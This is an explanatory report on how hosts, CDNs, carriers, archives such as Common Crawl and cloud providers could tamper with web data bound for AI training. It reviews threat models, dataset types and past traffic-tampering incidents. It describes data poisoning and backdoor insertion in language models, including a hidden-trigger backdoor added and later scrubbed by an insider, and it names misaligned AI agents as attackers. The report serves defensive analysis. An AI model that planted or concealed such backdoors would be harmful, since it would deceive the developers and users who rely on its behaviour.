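# Infrastructure providers as a threat to the integrity of AI training data

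## How does a web page become training data, and who handles it on the way?

Training data is the material an AI model learns from. For a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text, most of it comes from the public web. Image generators learn from pictures on the web and their captions. Developers need far more material than people could read, so they collect and sort it automatically. On its way from a page's author to a model's developer, the data passes through other companies and non-profits. These infrastructure operators host, transmit, cache, crawl, archive or store the data, and each holds it for a while.

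The worry is that one of these handlers could change the data unnoticed and so change the model. Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data so that the trained model behaves differently. For example, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) mixed short texts favouring one of two rival firms, such as the car makers Citroën and Renault, into training data. The trained models then leaned towards the favoured firm. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue is present. For example, a model might answer questions normally but produce gibberish whenever a question contains one rare phrase.

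Data has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorisation. Suppose a local history society writes on its website that the town's bridge opened in 1887. The data keeps its integrity if the society changes the year to 1886, but loses it if the hosting company makes the same change without the society's permission, even if 1886 is correct.

Most published studies of poisoned web data concern outsiders who tamper with pages. What they imply about operators is largely inference.

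### From the author's server to the developer's storage

The history society rents space on a hosting company's server. This server is the page's origin, the place where the site owner publishes it. The society decides on the wording, but the hosting company runs the server, including the disk that stores the file.

Many site owners also put a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers answer requests on the site's behalf, in front of the origin. *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (Thompson, Sadeghi Jahromi and Abdou, 2025) describes how visitors reach an "edge" server, which gets its content from the CDN's cache servers, which fetch it from the origin. The owner can direct visitors to the CDN with an alias in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, or can let the CDN run all the site's DNS records. Telecom carriers control the lines that connect these machines.

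The next step is the crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically and in bulk. Some developers run their own, but many rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit whose crawler is called CCBot. CCBot requests the society's page much as a browser would, and Common Crawl saves the complete response to an archive file in the WARC format. The archive therefore holds the page as the CDN delivered it, which may differ from what the society wrote.

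An archived page is still full of menus, code and layout. Extraction software keeps only the plain text, and filters then discard most of what remains. Graf and colleagues reran the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus, on pages that carry reader comments. The first set of rules checks addresses against blocklists and looks at document length, word length, the ratio of symbols to words, and repetition; 28.8% of the pages passed. Of those, 40.4% passed a language filter, which requires a predicted probability above 0.65 that the text is English. A quality classifier then passed 47.1% of the remaining pages, leaving about 5.5% of the original set. None of these filters compares a page with its origin, so a well-written page with a wrong date is as likely to pass as one with the right date.

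According to Graf and colleagues, three parties control this chain. Site owners decide what outsiders can post on a page, developers or data providers such as Common Crawl run the crawling, and developers run the filtering. That division suits their subject, outsiders posting comments, but it omits the hosting company, the CDN, and the carriers. It also omits the last operator on the route, the cloud company from which a developer may rent storage for the finished dataset before training.

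### Where the encryption ends

Web addresses that begin with "https" use TLS, an encryption protocol that protects data between two endpoints. A carrier between them can't read the page or alter it unnoticed. TLS doesn't protect the data from the endpoints themselves, so when a site uses a CDN as one of the endpoints, the CDN can read and alter the page.

When the crawler asks for the society's page, the DNS directs it to an edge server. That server presents a certificate, a document in which a certification authority ties the society's domain name to a cryptographic key. The crawler and the edge server agree on a session key, and the crawler sends its request encrypted with that key. The CDN decrypts the request and, if it has the page in its cache, answers from there. Otherwise it fetches the page from the origin over a second connection and encrypts it again for the crawler. *Quantifying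 User Password Exposure to Third-Party CDNs* (2023) calls the CDN in this position a man in the middle, and notes that clients cannot tell it from the origin server.

Cloudflare's *Encryption modes*, part of the documentation of the largest CDN, describes the same two connections and the site owner's options for protecting the second. In "Flexible" mode, the connection between Cloudflare and the origin is unencrypted, even though the visitor sees an https address, so a carrier there could read and change the page as well. "Full" mode can encrypt this connection but does not check that the server at the other end is the society's. "Full (strict)" mode also makes that check. Cloudflare recommends one of the two "Full" modes.

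Site owners give a CDN the means to answer in their name in several ways. Thompson and colleagues list three:

- With a custom certificate, the owner obtains the certificate and hands the CDN its private key.
- With a shared certificate, the CDN holds one certificate that lists the domains of many customers.
- With a delegated credential, the owner signs a short-lived permit, valid for seven days by default, and keeps the private key.

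Under "managed TLS", the platform generates the key and the site owner typically never receives a copy. In *Managed TLS Under Migration*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) moved test domains away from four such platforms and found that all four platforms could still authenticate as the sites until the old certificates expired.

Keeping the private key on a site's own servers, as Cloudflare's Keyless SSL allows, does not solve the problem. *InviCloak* (2022) points out that the CDN still holds the session key, so an attacker inside the CDN could go on reading and modifying the content. CDNs openly read decrypted traffic. In *Password reuse is rampant*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Radwan and Zejnilovic reported that 41% of successful logins on sites behind Cloudflare between September and November 2024 involved compromised passwords, a figure that could not be worked out from encrypted traffic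 alone.

CDNs also change what they pass on as part of their service. They compress and transform responses, add security headers and in some cases insert JavaScript, according to *CDN* (2025) in the Web Almanac, a yearly survey of how websites work. So a difference between the page the origin sends and the page the crawler receives does not prove tampering.

A publisher that uses a CDN depends completely on the CDN's good faith. *Stickler* (Levy, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2015) observes that HTTPS authenticates the connection to the CDN but does not verify that the content is the publisher's. A publisher can fetch samples of its own pages and compare them, but may miss changes that the CDN makes only for certain visitors or at certain times. The paper is concerned with people using browsers, but a crawler that relies on the same certificates is no better protected.

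How much of the web this concerns depends on what one counts. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) put Cloudflare in front of 23.9% of all websites on 16 July 2026, and an undated page of the same survey, *Usage statistics and market share of Cloudflare*, gives 24.7%. W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of reverse proxy services* (2025) put Cloudflare at 20.9% at the end of December 2025, far ahead of the next largest providers, Amazon's CloudFront (1.6%), Fastly (0.9%) and Akamai (0.8%). Web Almanac counts page requests on a sample of popular sites. In its 2025 data, CDNs served 35% of the HTML pages, and 71% among the thousand most popular sites. Cloudflare served 58% of the CDN-served pages, or roughly a fifth of all pages in the sample, which is close to W3Techs' 20.9% for December 2025.

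### Fingerprints and signatures

TLS protects a connection, while two other techniques protect the content itself, whoever delivers it. One is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. If the history society publishes the hash of its page and someone on the way changes 1887 to 1878, a reader can detect the change because the altered page has a different hash. This works only if the reader gets the published hash by a route the attacker doesn't control, since otherwise the attacker can replace both the page and the hash.

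A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a given key approved exactly this data. The society would sign the page with a key that it never gives to the CDN. The CDN could deliver the page and its signature, but it could not make a valid signature for a page that says 1878.

Levy and colleagues recommend hashes for files that will rarely change and signatures for those that will, because a publisher can sign a new version without sending everyone a new hash. A CDN could still serve an old page with a valid signature, so the Stickler system adds an expiry date to everything the publisher signs. Ordinary web pages come with neither a hash nor a signature of this kind.

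### Lists of addresses and stored copies

Developers and researchers who use someone else's dataset get either an index-type dataset or a snapshot dataset, and the type determines whose copy of the data they train on. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard description of both types, but calls index-type datasets "distributed" and snapshot datasets "centralized".

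An index-type dataset lists the addresses of files but does not include the files themselves. The maintainer publishes *N* pairs (*url*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ), where *c*ᵢ is a label or caption for the content at the address when it was collected, at time *t*ᵢ. LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, consists of five billion image addresses with captions; the images would fill several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the files, so each user downloads them from the original sites at a later time *t*ᵢ′, usually with a tool that a third party maintains.

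The user's copy is whatever the host or CDN returns on the day of the download, while the caption stays the same. By then, a picture may have moved or vanished, or the domain may have a new owner. Two laboratories that both "trained on LAION" may therefore hold different pictures for the same entry. When two parties request the same address and receive different content, they have a split view, which they can't detect from an index of bare addresses. A maintainer can help by adding a hash of each file to the index, though this has complications.

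A snapshot dataset, such as a Wikipedia dump or a Common Crawl archive, is a stored copy of the content at one time. The curator fetches each page once, at *t*ᵢ, and every user downloads the result from the curator's storage, so all users should receive the same bytes. If the society's CDN delivered a wrong date on the day of the crawl, every user gets the wrong date, and a correction a week later does not change that snapshot.

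The hosts and CDNs of the original sites handle the contents of an index-type dataset every time someone downloads it. With a snapshot, they handle each page only once, when the crawler fetches it. After that, the organisations that store and distribute the snapshot handle the data. For open language-model corpora, these are mostly Common Crawl and the companies that serve its files.

### Common Crawl

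Gil Elbaz, who had sold an earlier company to Google, founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers the kind of web data that only large search companies had. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, he still chairs the board, his family's foundation is the main funder, and the staff numbers about 18. Common Crawl had three employees when Baack (2024) studied it for Mozilla in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*.

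Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month. The latest ran from 6 to 19 November 2026 and holds 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, or 382 tebibytes before compression (Common Crawl, *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The crawl's 100,000 WARC files contain the web servers' complete responses. Common Crawl also supplies the pages' plain text in WET files and metadata in WAT files. Its crawler prioritizes sites that are central in the web's network of links, and cuts files off at 5 mebibytes. Baack stresses that the crawls are neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it.

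Common Crawl describes its WARC files as immutable once written. They lie in a data centre region of Amazon Web Services in Northern Virginia, and Amazon sponsors the hosting. Users reach them by several routes:

- Those who work inside Amazon's cloud read directly from its storage service, S3, for which they need an Amazon login.
- Those outside it download through CloudFront, Amazon's CDN. Nagel (2022), in *Introducing CloudFront as a new way to access Common Crawl data*, announced this route for both http and https. Over plain http, TLS does not protect the files from the carriers in between.
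- Since April 2026 there has been a further copy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Common Crawl wrote in September that the April, May and June crawls were available there, in the same directory layout as on S3, with a CDN in front to speed up reading.

Users do not always choose among these deliberately. Daft, a tool for processing large datasets, reads from the Hugging Face copy if the crawl is available there and the user has not set Daft up to work inside Amazon's cloud. Two teams can therefore get the April 2026 crawl from different companies, though the files should be identical.

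Most developers start from filtered versions of the raw archive, such as Google's C4 or Hugging Face's FineWeb. Each version adds another organisation that has processed the data and another place that stores it. The original source is nearly always Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues report that it supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, and 100% in both FineWeb and DCLM, a corpus that researchers built for comparing ways of selecting training data. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

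Those percentages describe open corpora, whose makers publish what went into them. Less is known about what commercial models were trained on. Baack found that at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 had used filtered Common Crawl data, but the developers of some of the best-known ones, including GPT-4, had disclosed nothing about their training data.

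## What could each kind of operator change, and what do existing threat models assume?

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what the attacker can do, and whom the defender trusts. Infrastructure operators have such different powers that no single threat model fits them all. A telecom company that carries an encrypted page can do little more than delay it, but a cloud company that stores a finished training set could rewrite any document in it unless the developer has taken precautions.

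### Four positions on the route

The powers and limits below are inferences from how these services work. They are not findings from experiments on training data.

| Position | What it can read | What it can change | Whom a change would reach | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host or CDN | Its customers' pages and the requests for them | Any page or file it serves, for all visitors or only for some | Readers, crawlers, and users of index-type datasets that list the page | It serves only its customers' sites; owners can compare what it delivers with their own copy |
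| Carrier | Unencrypted traffic in full; for TLS traffic, only who connects to whom, when, and how much they send | Unencrypted traffic; it can block or delay TLS traffic but can't alter it unnoticed | Anyone whose unencrypted traffic crosses its lines | TLS |
| Crawler or archive | Every page it fetches | Stored pages, their metadata, and the selection of pages | Everyone who uses the snapshot or a dataset made from it | Owners can look up their own pages; earlier downloads reveal later changes |
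| Cloud storage or compute | Stored data and running programs, unless the customer encrypts or isolates them | The finished dataset and the training run | One developer or, if it stores a public archive, everyone who downloads from it | The customer's own copies and hashes, encryption, isolated machines |

If the history society's hosting company changed the year of the bridge's opening from 1887 to 1878, the society would see the wrong year the next time it looked at its site. A CDN can leave the original alone and alter only the copy it delivers. How much of a site it can alter depends on how the owner uses it. Levy and colleagues describe some sites that use a CDN only for cached files at a separate address, and others that send every request through it. *SoK* (2019), a survey of how websites delegate authority, points out that a CDN that also runs a site's name servers fully controls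 where the whole domain leads.

A CDN can also follow one client's requests across many publishers' sites, according to *OCDN* (2017), a proposal for CDNs that can't read what they serve. A crawler is a client, so a CDN that recognises one can see which pages it collects from the CDN's customers.

Carriers can do much less, because TLS is designed to prevent this kind of interference. Its protection depends on the certification authorities, which *Quantifying User Password Exposure to Third-Party CDNs* describes as "totally trusted". If an authority issued a certificate for the society's domain to the wrong party, that party could pose as the society's site. Otherwise, a carrier can alter only unencrypted traffic, such as Common Crawl files that users download over http. Carriers have rewritten unencrypted pages before, for instance to insert advertising.

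An archive's changes would spread furthest. If it stored 1878 where the society's site had 1887, every dataset made from that crawl would contain the error. The society could find the error if it thought to look up its own page in the archive. If the archive altered a file after publishing it, its version would differ from the copies other people had already downloaded, but if it altered the file before publication, there would be no earlier download to compare it with.

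Cloud storage comes last on the route, after the developer's filters. A provider there may also run the computers on which the model trains, so it could interfere with more than the data. Customers can reduce this exposure by renting confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware shields from the provider. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already offer them, and that the provider can't read the data inside but still controls how the machine is set up. The paper is about running finished models, but a developer could apply the same idea to training.

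One company can fill several of these roles. Amazon stores Common Crawl's archive, delivers it through its own CDN, and rents out computers on which developers process it. Comparing a file from Amazon's storage with the same file from its CDN may catch a transmission error, but does little to show whether Amazon changed the file. To check that, a user needs a copy that another company has held.

### Four ways an operator becomes hostile

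A company's management might choose to alter data for commercial or political reasons. The usual argument that this is unlikely is economic, since the provider's business relies on customers' trust, which any detected tampering would destroy. On this reasoning, *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* treats the cloud provider as "honest-but-curious", meaning that it does its job correctly but reads whatever it can. The paper explicitly leaves out a fully malicious cloud. The economic argument is plausible for large companies with many customers, but if customers can't notice a change, the provider risks little by making one.

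**Under state compulsion.** A government with authority over a company might order it to alter data, and might forbid it to tell anyone. The economic argument is then much weaker, since refusing could harm the company more than complying. This case gets little attention in threat models for training data. Carlini and colleagues mention that an attacker might coerce a website's owner into changing content, but set this aside as more sophisticated than the attacks they study. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list four routes for states, none of which is a legal order to a supplier: network intrusion, recruited insiders, supply-chain compromise and social engineering.

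**After a breach.** An intruder may control the systems of an honest operator. If the intruder's real target is one of the operator's customers, this is a supply-chain compromise. *InviCloak* addresses an attacker inside a CDN, which covers this case. The intruder may reach only some of the operator's machines, and the operator has good reason to look for the intrusion and repair the damage. However, the operator's good reputation doesn't protect the customer, because the operator may not know what its servers are sending.

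**Through a rogue employee.** *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on checking the work of companies that customise AI models for clients, gives the example of a malicious employee at the provider who adds backdoor data to the training set, then removes it after training. The client can't detect the backdoor without knowing the cue that activates it, and the remaining dataset looks clean. Inspecting the stored files later would therefore be no substitute for a record of what they contained during training.

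Internal access rules limit what one employee can do. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI developers require several people to approve any change to a dataset, and the same rule would suit operators. The law also deters employees, though unevenly. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested this act against employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. They also note that the categories overlap, since an intelligence service may recruit the employee.

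Who causes a change matters more for preventing it than for detecting it. A crawler that receives 1878 instead of 1887 gets the same wrong page whether the CDN's management, a government, an intruder or an engineer is responsible, so a technical check on the data can work whatever the cause. Among preventive measures, contracts and reputation mainly restrain a company's own choices, and access rules mainly restrain its staff.

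### Attackers in the published threat models

Carlini and colleagues assume an adversary with few resources and little skill, who can change what a small set of web addresses, *S*_adv, returns. The adversary has no inside knowledge and can't alter the captions in an index-type dataset or add addresses to it. They also assume that everyone who handles the dataset is honest, so maintainers give every user the same index, curators give every user the same snapshot, and the download software retrieves the files faithfully.

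A hostile host or CDN partly fits this description. It controls what certain addresses return, and the threat model doesn't depend on how the adversary got that control. The difference is scale, because *S*_adv for a CDN would include the pages of every customer it serves. Carlini and colleagues' findings about outsiders who take over addresses should therefore also apply to hosts and CDNs, although they did not test any.

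Their treatment of snapshots contains a further assumption. With *t*ᵢ again the time at which the curator copies a page, let Δ be the time that someone needs to notice a malicious change. On Wikipedia, Δ is how long volunteers take to revert a bad edit. An adversary's change then enters the snapshot undetected if the adversary makes it at a time *t̂*ᵢ with

*t*ᵢ − Δ ≤ *t̂*ᵢ ≤ *t*ᵢ.

An earlier change will probably be gone by the time the curator copies the page, and a later one won't be in the copy. This assumes that the people who watch the page see the same content as the curator, which is true if the host is honest. A hostile host or CDN could create a split view by showing them different content, and Δ would then no longer measure how long the change survives.

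The threat model does not cover the other kinds of operator. It leaves out carriers because Carlini and colleagues put interference with unencrypted traffic out of scope, remarking that it could only make their attacks more successful. It leaves out hostile archives because it assumes that curators are honest. It also ends once the user has downloaded a "local copy", so it does not cover cloud storage, where another company holds the copy.

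Carlini and colleagues say that their assumptions match the trust users already place in maintainers, curators and download tools, and so offer the quickest route to a working defence. They don't claim that these parties deserve that trust, and later in the paper they point out that a compromised maintainer could send different datasets to different users.

Graf and colleagues assume an even weaker adversary, who uses the web as an ordinary reader or author would. This person can post comments and run publicly released filtering software, but has no access to the developer's training code, data, computers or model, and doesn't know which pages the crawler will visit. The adversary may want to push certain claims on the model's future users or to make the model worse.

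Most of these restrictions don't apply to a host. It can alter the page itself, so it doesn't need a comment form, and it can see from its server logs which pages a crawler has fetched. It still has no access to the developer's pipeline, but a cloud company that stores the training set does, so little of this threat model applies to that company.

Banerjee and Aarne classify attackers by identity instead of position. They list nation states, insiders, misaligned AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) and terrorist organisations. An infrastructure company can appear in this scheme as a supplier that a state compromises or as an insider's employer, but there is no category for a company that chooses to act against its customers. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, has a broader list. It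 includes cybercriminals, whom Banerjee and Aarne leave out because they think such attacks offer little profit, and corporate competitors. Hershkovitz also wants governments to treat cloud platforms as possible targets.

Banerjee and Aarne also divide attacks by the access they require. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from web-scale data, and outsiders can influence it by putting material on the public web. Post-training is the shorter second stage, which shapes how the model behaves. It mostly uses private data, so an attacker generally needs to be inside the AI company. A cloud provider doesn't fit this division, because its staff are outsiders to the AI company but may run the storage that holds both kinds of data.

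### A notation for attackers who cooperate

Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attackers who help one another, propose a notation that makes such gaps easier to see. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security.) They describe an attacker by seven items:

TM = (Obj, Role, Cap, Opt, K_M, I, K_D)

- *Obj* is the objective, such as poisoning the model or stealing it.
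- *Role* is the attacker's part in making or using the model.
- *Cap* records whether the attacker is honest-but-curious or malicious, that is, willing to depart from the job it is supposed to do.
- *Opt* records whether the attacker adapts to the model's answers.
- *K_M* and *K_D* are the attacker's knowledge of the model and of the data.
- *I* is how often the attacker can query the model.

A CDN that altered pages would have poisoning as its objective and "malicious" as its capability. It would need no access to the model, and it would know part of the training data, namely the pages it serves. But it fits none of the eight roles that Duddu and colleagues list: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider and client. Common Crawl fits "data provider", the party that gathers data from its owners and processes it, whereas a CDN, a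 carrier or a storage company only handles data on behalf of one of these parties. The notation allows additions, so a researcher could define a ninth role and specify its powers.

Operators can also work together. For instance, an intelligence service with a motive might recruit an employee with access. However, Duddu and colleagues cover only two kinds of cooperation. In the first, someone who poisons the training data makes a later attack on the finished model easier, such as working out whether a particular record was in the training data. In the second, two attackers both target the finished model, and one passes on what it has learned. Their literature search found 28 papers on the first kind and 12 on the second. Neither kind includes two operators who both handle data before training, such as a host and an archive.

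### Threat models with a hostile operator

Some researchers do treat the operator as the adversary. Levy and colleagues assume a malicious CDN, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* assumes a malicious provider of model training. Both papers concern an operator and the people it directly serves. In the first, those people are the publisher who pays the CDN and the visitors who load the publisher's pages. In the second, they are the clients who hire the provider to adapt a model.

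Training on web data is different because the developer is usually not a customer of the companies that handle the pages. The history society has a contract with its CDN and could ask for an explanation or leave, but the developer whose model learns the wrong date has no agreement with that CDN and may not know it was involved. The developer is a paying customer who can negotiate terms and demand records only at the end of the route, where it rents storage and computers. Even there, *Trusting What You Cannot See* suggests that the client needs technical evidence, since a backdoored model can pass normal quality checks.

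### What an upstream operator does not control

Being able to alter a page doesn't let an operator decide what a model learns from it. Banerjee and Aarne call pre-training poisoning a "spray and pray" operation because attackers can't precisely control whether their data gets through filtering, whether the developer selects it, or whether it influences the model as they intend. They are writing about attackers in general, but the point applies to any operator upstream of the developer's filters.

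A host can easily place text on a page, but whether the text survives extraction and filtering depends on the crawler and the developer. Extraction alone can remove it. Graf and colleagues examined automated advertising as a way to get text into training data and found that the advertisements' main content never appeared in the extracted text, so this route was unlikely to work.

Later training can weaken the effect of changes that get through. Graf and colleagues took models they had biased towards one firm and trained them further on clean examples of instructions and answers. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment tested a preference between firms, so the figures may not hold for large commercial models or for other kinds of change. Duddu and colleagues note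 that neither data owners nor data providers can access the settings that govern training, so data suppliers have no say in this later stage.

The counterargument is strongest for hosts, CDNs and carriers, which see only their own part of the web and none of the developer's work. It is weaker for a crawler or archive, which determines what pages are available for selection. Its strength also depends on how much the developer keeps private. Anyone can run the filters behind an open corpus and see what gets through, which is why Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to keep their filtering methods confidential.

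Much of the argument doesn't apply to cloud storage. A provider that holds the finished dataset could change it after extraction, filtering and selection, and the change would go into training unless the developer checked the data again. If the provider also holds the post-training data, the developer can't count on later training to dilute the change.

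## Have network and hosting operators altered traffic before?

In the documented cases, someone on the delivery path changed web content being sent to people using browsers, in order to advertise, save bandwidth, censor, conduct surveillance or commit fraud. None of the cases concerned AI training, but they show what operators have done when they had the opportunity, how long others took to notice, and which gaps have closed since.

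### Carriers that rewrote pages

In the 2000s most web pages travelled unencrypted, so any carrier on the route could rewrite them. In December 2007, members of a network neutrality mailing list were discussing how the carrier Rogers had modified Google's home page. Reis (2007), in *Toolkit for detecting ISP modifications to web pages*, offered them the "web tripwire". This is JavaScript inside a page that compares the HTML the browser received with the HTML the server sent, and reports any difference to the publisher.

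For *Detecting In-Flight Page Changes with Web Tripwires*, Reis, Gribble and colleagues had put a test page online that July and attracted visitors through the news sites Slashdot and Digg. In 20 days, browsers at 50,171 IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet) loaded the page, and a script in it detected changes at 657 of them (1.3%). Software on the visitors' own computers, mostly pop-up and advertising blockers, caused about 70% of the changes. Carriers appeared to have altered the page on purpose at only 46 addresses, fewer than one in a thousand, either to compress it or to insert advertisements. MetroFi, which ran free wireless networks, added advertisements to every page. NebuAd, an advertising company that worked through several carriers, sometimes altered only pages under .com. These figures are lower bounds because the script could not detect carriers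 that altered other pages but not the test page, or that removed the script itself.

Some of the inserted code spread beyond the person whose connection it affected. One firewall program added its code to comment boxes, and Reis and colleagues found 28 places on the social network MySpace where that code had become part of a published comment or blog. They saw the same thing happen with scripts that compress images, a technique mobile carriers used. A crawler that later collected those pages would have received the stray code even if neither the server nor the crawler's connection had altered them.

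Nine years after the tripwire experiment, Chung, Choffnes and Mislove measured tampering through a paid service instead of recruiting visitors (*Tunneling for Transparency*, 2016). The service, Luminati, sends its customers' requests through the computers of people who use Hola, a free tool for getting around regional blocks. The researchers fetched test files from their own server through each of 49,545 computers in 171 countries and compared what arrived with what they had sent. The HTML page had changed for 472 computers (0.95%) and the image for 694 (1.4%).

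To distinguish changes made by carriers from those made by software on the computers, the researchers checked whether computers on the same network received the same change. For HTML, they found only one clear case of a carrier making the change, an internet provider called Internet Rimon that filters its customers' web traffic. Most of the other inserted code came from malware. For images, all 12 networks with enough data belonged to mobile carriers, which were compressing pictures to save bandwidth. On Vodacom's network in South Africa, 83 of 88 computers received an altered image. A compressed picture looks much like the original but has a different hash, so a hash check would flag it even though nobody meant any harm.

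Chung and colleagues also had 753,111 computers look up a domain that did not exist. Of these, 4.8% received the address of another page, often filled with advertisements, instead of an error. The carriers' own DNS servers gave nearly nine in ten of these false answers. Index-type datasets contain many addresses that no longer work, so anyone who downloaded one through such a DNS server could receive advertising pages in place of the listed content.

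Widespread HTTPS has closed most of this gap. *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020) reports that encryption covered 74% to 95% of daily web traffic by 2020. Carriers can still alter the remainder, as well as traffic between a CDN and an origin server where the site owner has left that connection unencrypted. Crawlers were probably never much exposed to the advertising and compression, however, because carriers made these changes close to their own subscribers, on home, mobile and free wireless connections, and bulk crawlers normally run in data centres.

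### The Great Cannon

A change made close to a website reaches everyone who requests the page from beyond that point, wherever they are. In March 2015, a flood of web requests hit GreatFire.org, a group that helps people get around Chinese censorship. Ten days later, a flood also hit the group's pages on GitHub, a site for sharing software code. According to Citizen Lab's *China's Great Cannon* (2015), the requests came from the browsers of uninvolved people outside China who had visited sites that use advertising or visitor statistics from Baidu, the Chinese search company. When their browsers requested a script from Baidu, a system on the network path sometimes intercepted the request and sent back a different script that made the browser join the attack.

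Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, named this system the Great Cannon and showed that it was separate from the Great Firewall, China's censorship system. The Great Firewall inspects copies of traffic, so it can inject forged messages that break a connection but can't stop the genuine reply from arriving. In this attack, no genuine reply followed the malicious one, and Baidu answered normally when the researchers repeated the request, so the first request had never reached Baidu. This finding is consistent with Baidu's statement that its servers were not compromised. Baidu's logs would have held no trace of the false replies.

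The Great Cannon also left most traffic unaltered. It replied to 526 of 30,000 test requests from three of the researchers' addresses, or 1.75%, and did not reply to any from a fourth. Someone who fetched the script once to check for tampering would almost certainly have received the genuine version. This was a split view in which the recipients of the altered version appeared to be chosen at random.

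Citizen Lab attributed the system to the Chinese government. It sat on the same links as the Great Firewall in the networks of two carriers, China Telecom and China Unicom, and the packets it injected had the same odd numbering pattern as the firewall's. Its targets were also organisations the government had openly criticised. Officials deflected questions about the attack. The case shows that a state can use carriers' lines to alter content on its way to foreign readers, but this evidence doesn't establish how much the carriers themselves knew or did.

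*A Javascript-based DDoS Attack as seen by Safe Browsing* (Provos, 2015), written for Google, points out that the injection would have been impossible if the whole web had encrypted its traffic with TLS.

### Software that opens encrypted connections

TLS does not protect traffic from an intermediary that the recipient's device trusts. Antivirus programs and office networks commonly use this to look for malware in encrypted traffic. The browser connects to the program or network device, which opens a second connection to the website and reads the content that passes between them. The browser accepts this because someone has installed the intermediary's root certificate, which the intermediary can use to issue certificates for any domain.

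*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* measures how common interception is. Each browser opens a TLS connection in a recognisable way, so if a visitor's browser claims to be Firefox but the connection opens the way an antivirus product's would, something between the browser and the site has intercepted it. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017) applied this test to 7.75 billion connections. They found interception in 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% of those to a group of shopping sites, and 10.9% of those to Cloudflare from the United States.

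Cloudflare's figure needs the most caution. The raw rate was 31%, which Durumeric and colleagues attributed mostly to automated programs posing as browsers. They discarded much of the data to arrive at 10.9%. Even the lowest of the three rates is far above earlier estimates. Chung and colleagues found replaced certificates on 4,540 of 807,910 computers (0.56%), and *Analyzing Forged SSL Certificates in the Wild* put the share of tampered connections at 0.2%. Part of the difference may come from who was measured, since home computers running Hola are unlikely to represent office networks.

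All three studies counted encrypted connections that a third party had opened, whether or not it changed the content. Among the cases on the shopping sites where Durumeric and colleagues could identify the product, 58% were antivirus software, 35% were corporate network devices and 1% were malware. Antivirus software and corporate network devices are supposed to inspect pages and block dangerous ones. The figures therefore show how often a third party was able to alter an encrypted page, but very little about how often one did.

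A carrier can't do this to a crawler from outside, because the crawler's machines would need to have the carrier's root certificate installed. But the crawler could be exposed if the company running it sent its traffic through an inspection device. Durumeric and colleagues tested 12 such devices and found that five introduced severe weaknesses, including failure to check the website's certificate properly. A crawler behind one of those devices would appear to have a secure connection even while an attacker further along the route posed as the website.

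### False and compulsory certificates

Instead of getting a certificate onto the recipient's device, an interceptor can obtain a false one from an authority that browsers already trust. An intruder did this in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. The intruder entered the company's network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates that it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem.

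DigiNotar had failed to revoke a fraudulent certificate valid for all of Google's subdomains. For weeks, someone used it to pose as Google, until its contents appeared in a public post on 28 August, about ten weeks after the break-in. Browsers at 298,140 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran, checked whether the certificate was still valid. The attackers had probably fed false entries to DNS servers there. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found traces that pointed to an intruder in Iran and concluded that the aim was to spy on users. Some users may have landed on fake Google pages made to collect their passwords.

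The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so the absence of suspicious entries did not show that nothing had happened. A CDN or an archive would face the same problem if it tried to establish, after a breach, which pages its servers had altered.

Certificate Transparency has since narrowed this gap by having certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs. Chrome now requires such a record for certificates from publicly trusted authorities. A domain owner who monitors the logs can spot certificates for their domain that they didn't request. The logs don't prevent an authority from issuing such a certificate, and they help only if someone checks them.

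On 17 July 2019, carriers in Kazakhstan began telling customers to install the government's root certificate on every device, for "security" purposes. A discussion began the next day on the bug tracker of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Sundara Raman and colleagues detected the interception from 20 July with a system that monitors network interference from abroad. They then tested the 10,000 most popular domains and found that 37 triggered it, including 20 Google services and 7 domains connected with Facebook. The interception took place only in the network of Kazakhtelecom, the largest carrier, and affected between 7% and 24% of the 6,736 servers tested, depending on where the researchers connected from.

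The researchers saw no change to the content of any page, though they could not exclude selective changes. The choice of sites suggested that the purpose was surveillance. The system worked on connections in both directions, so the researchers could trigger it from North America by contacting servers inside Kazakhstan. A foreign crawler could have triggered it the same way, but only by requesting one of the 37 domains from a server there.

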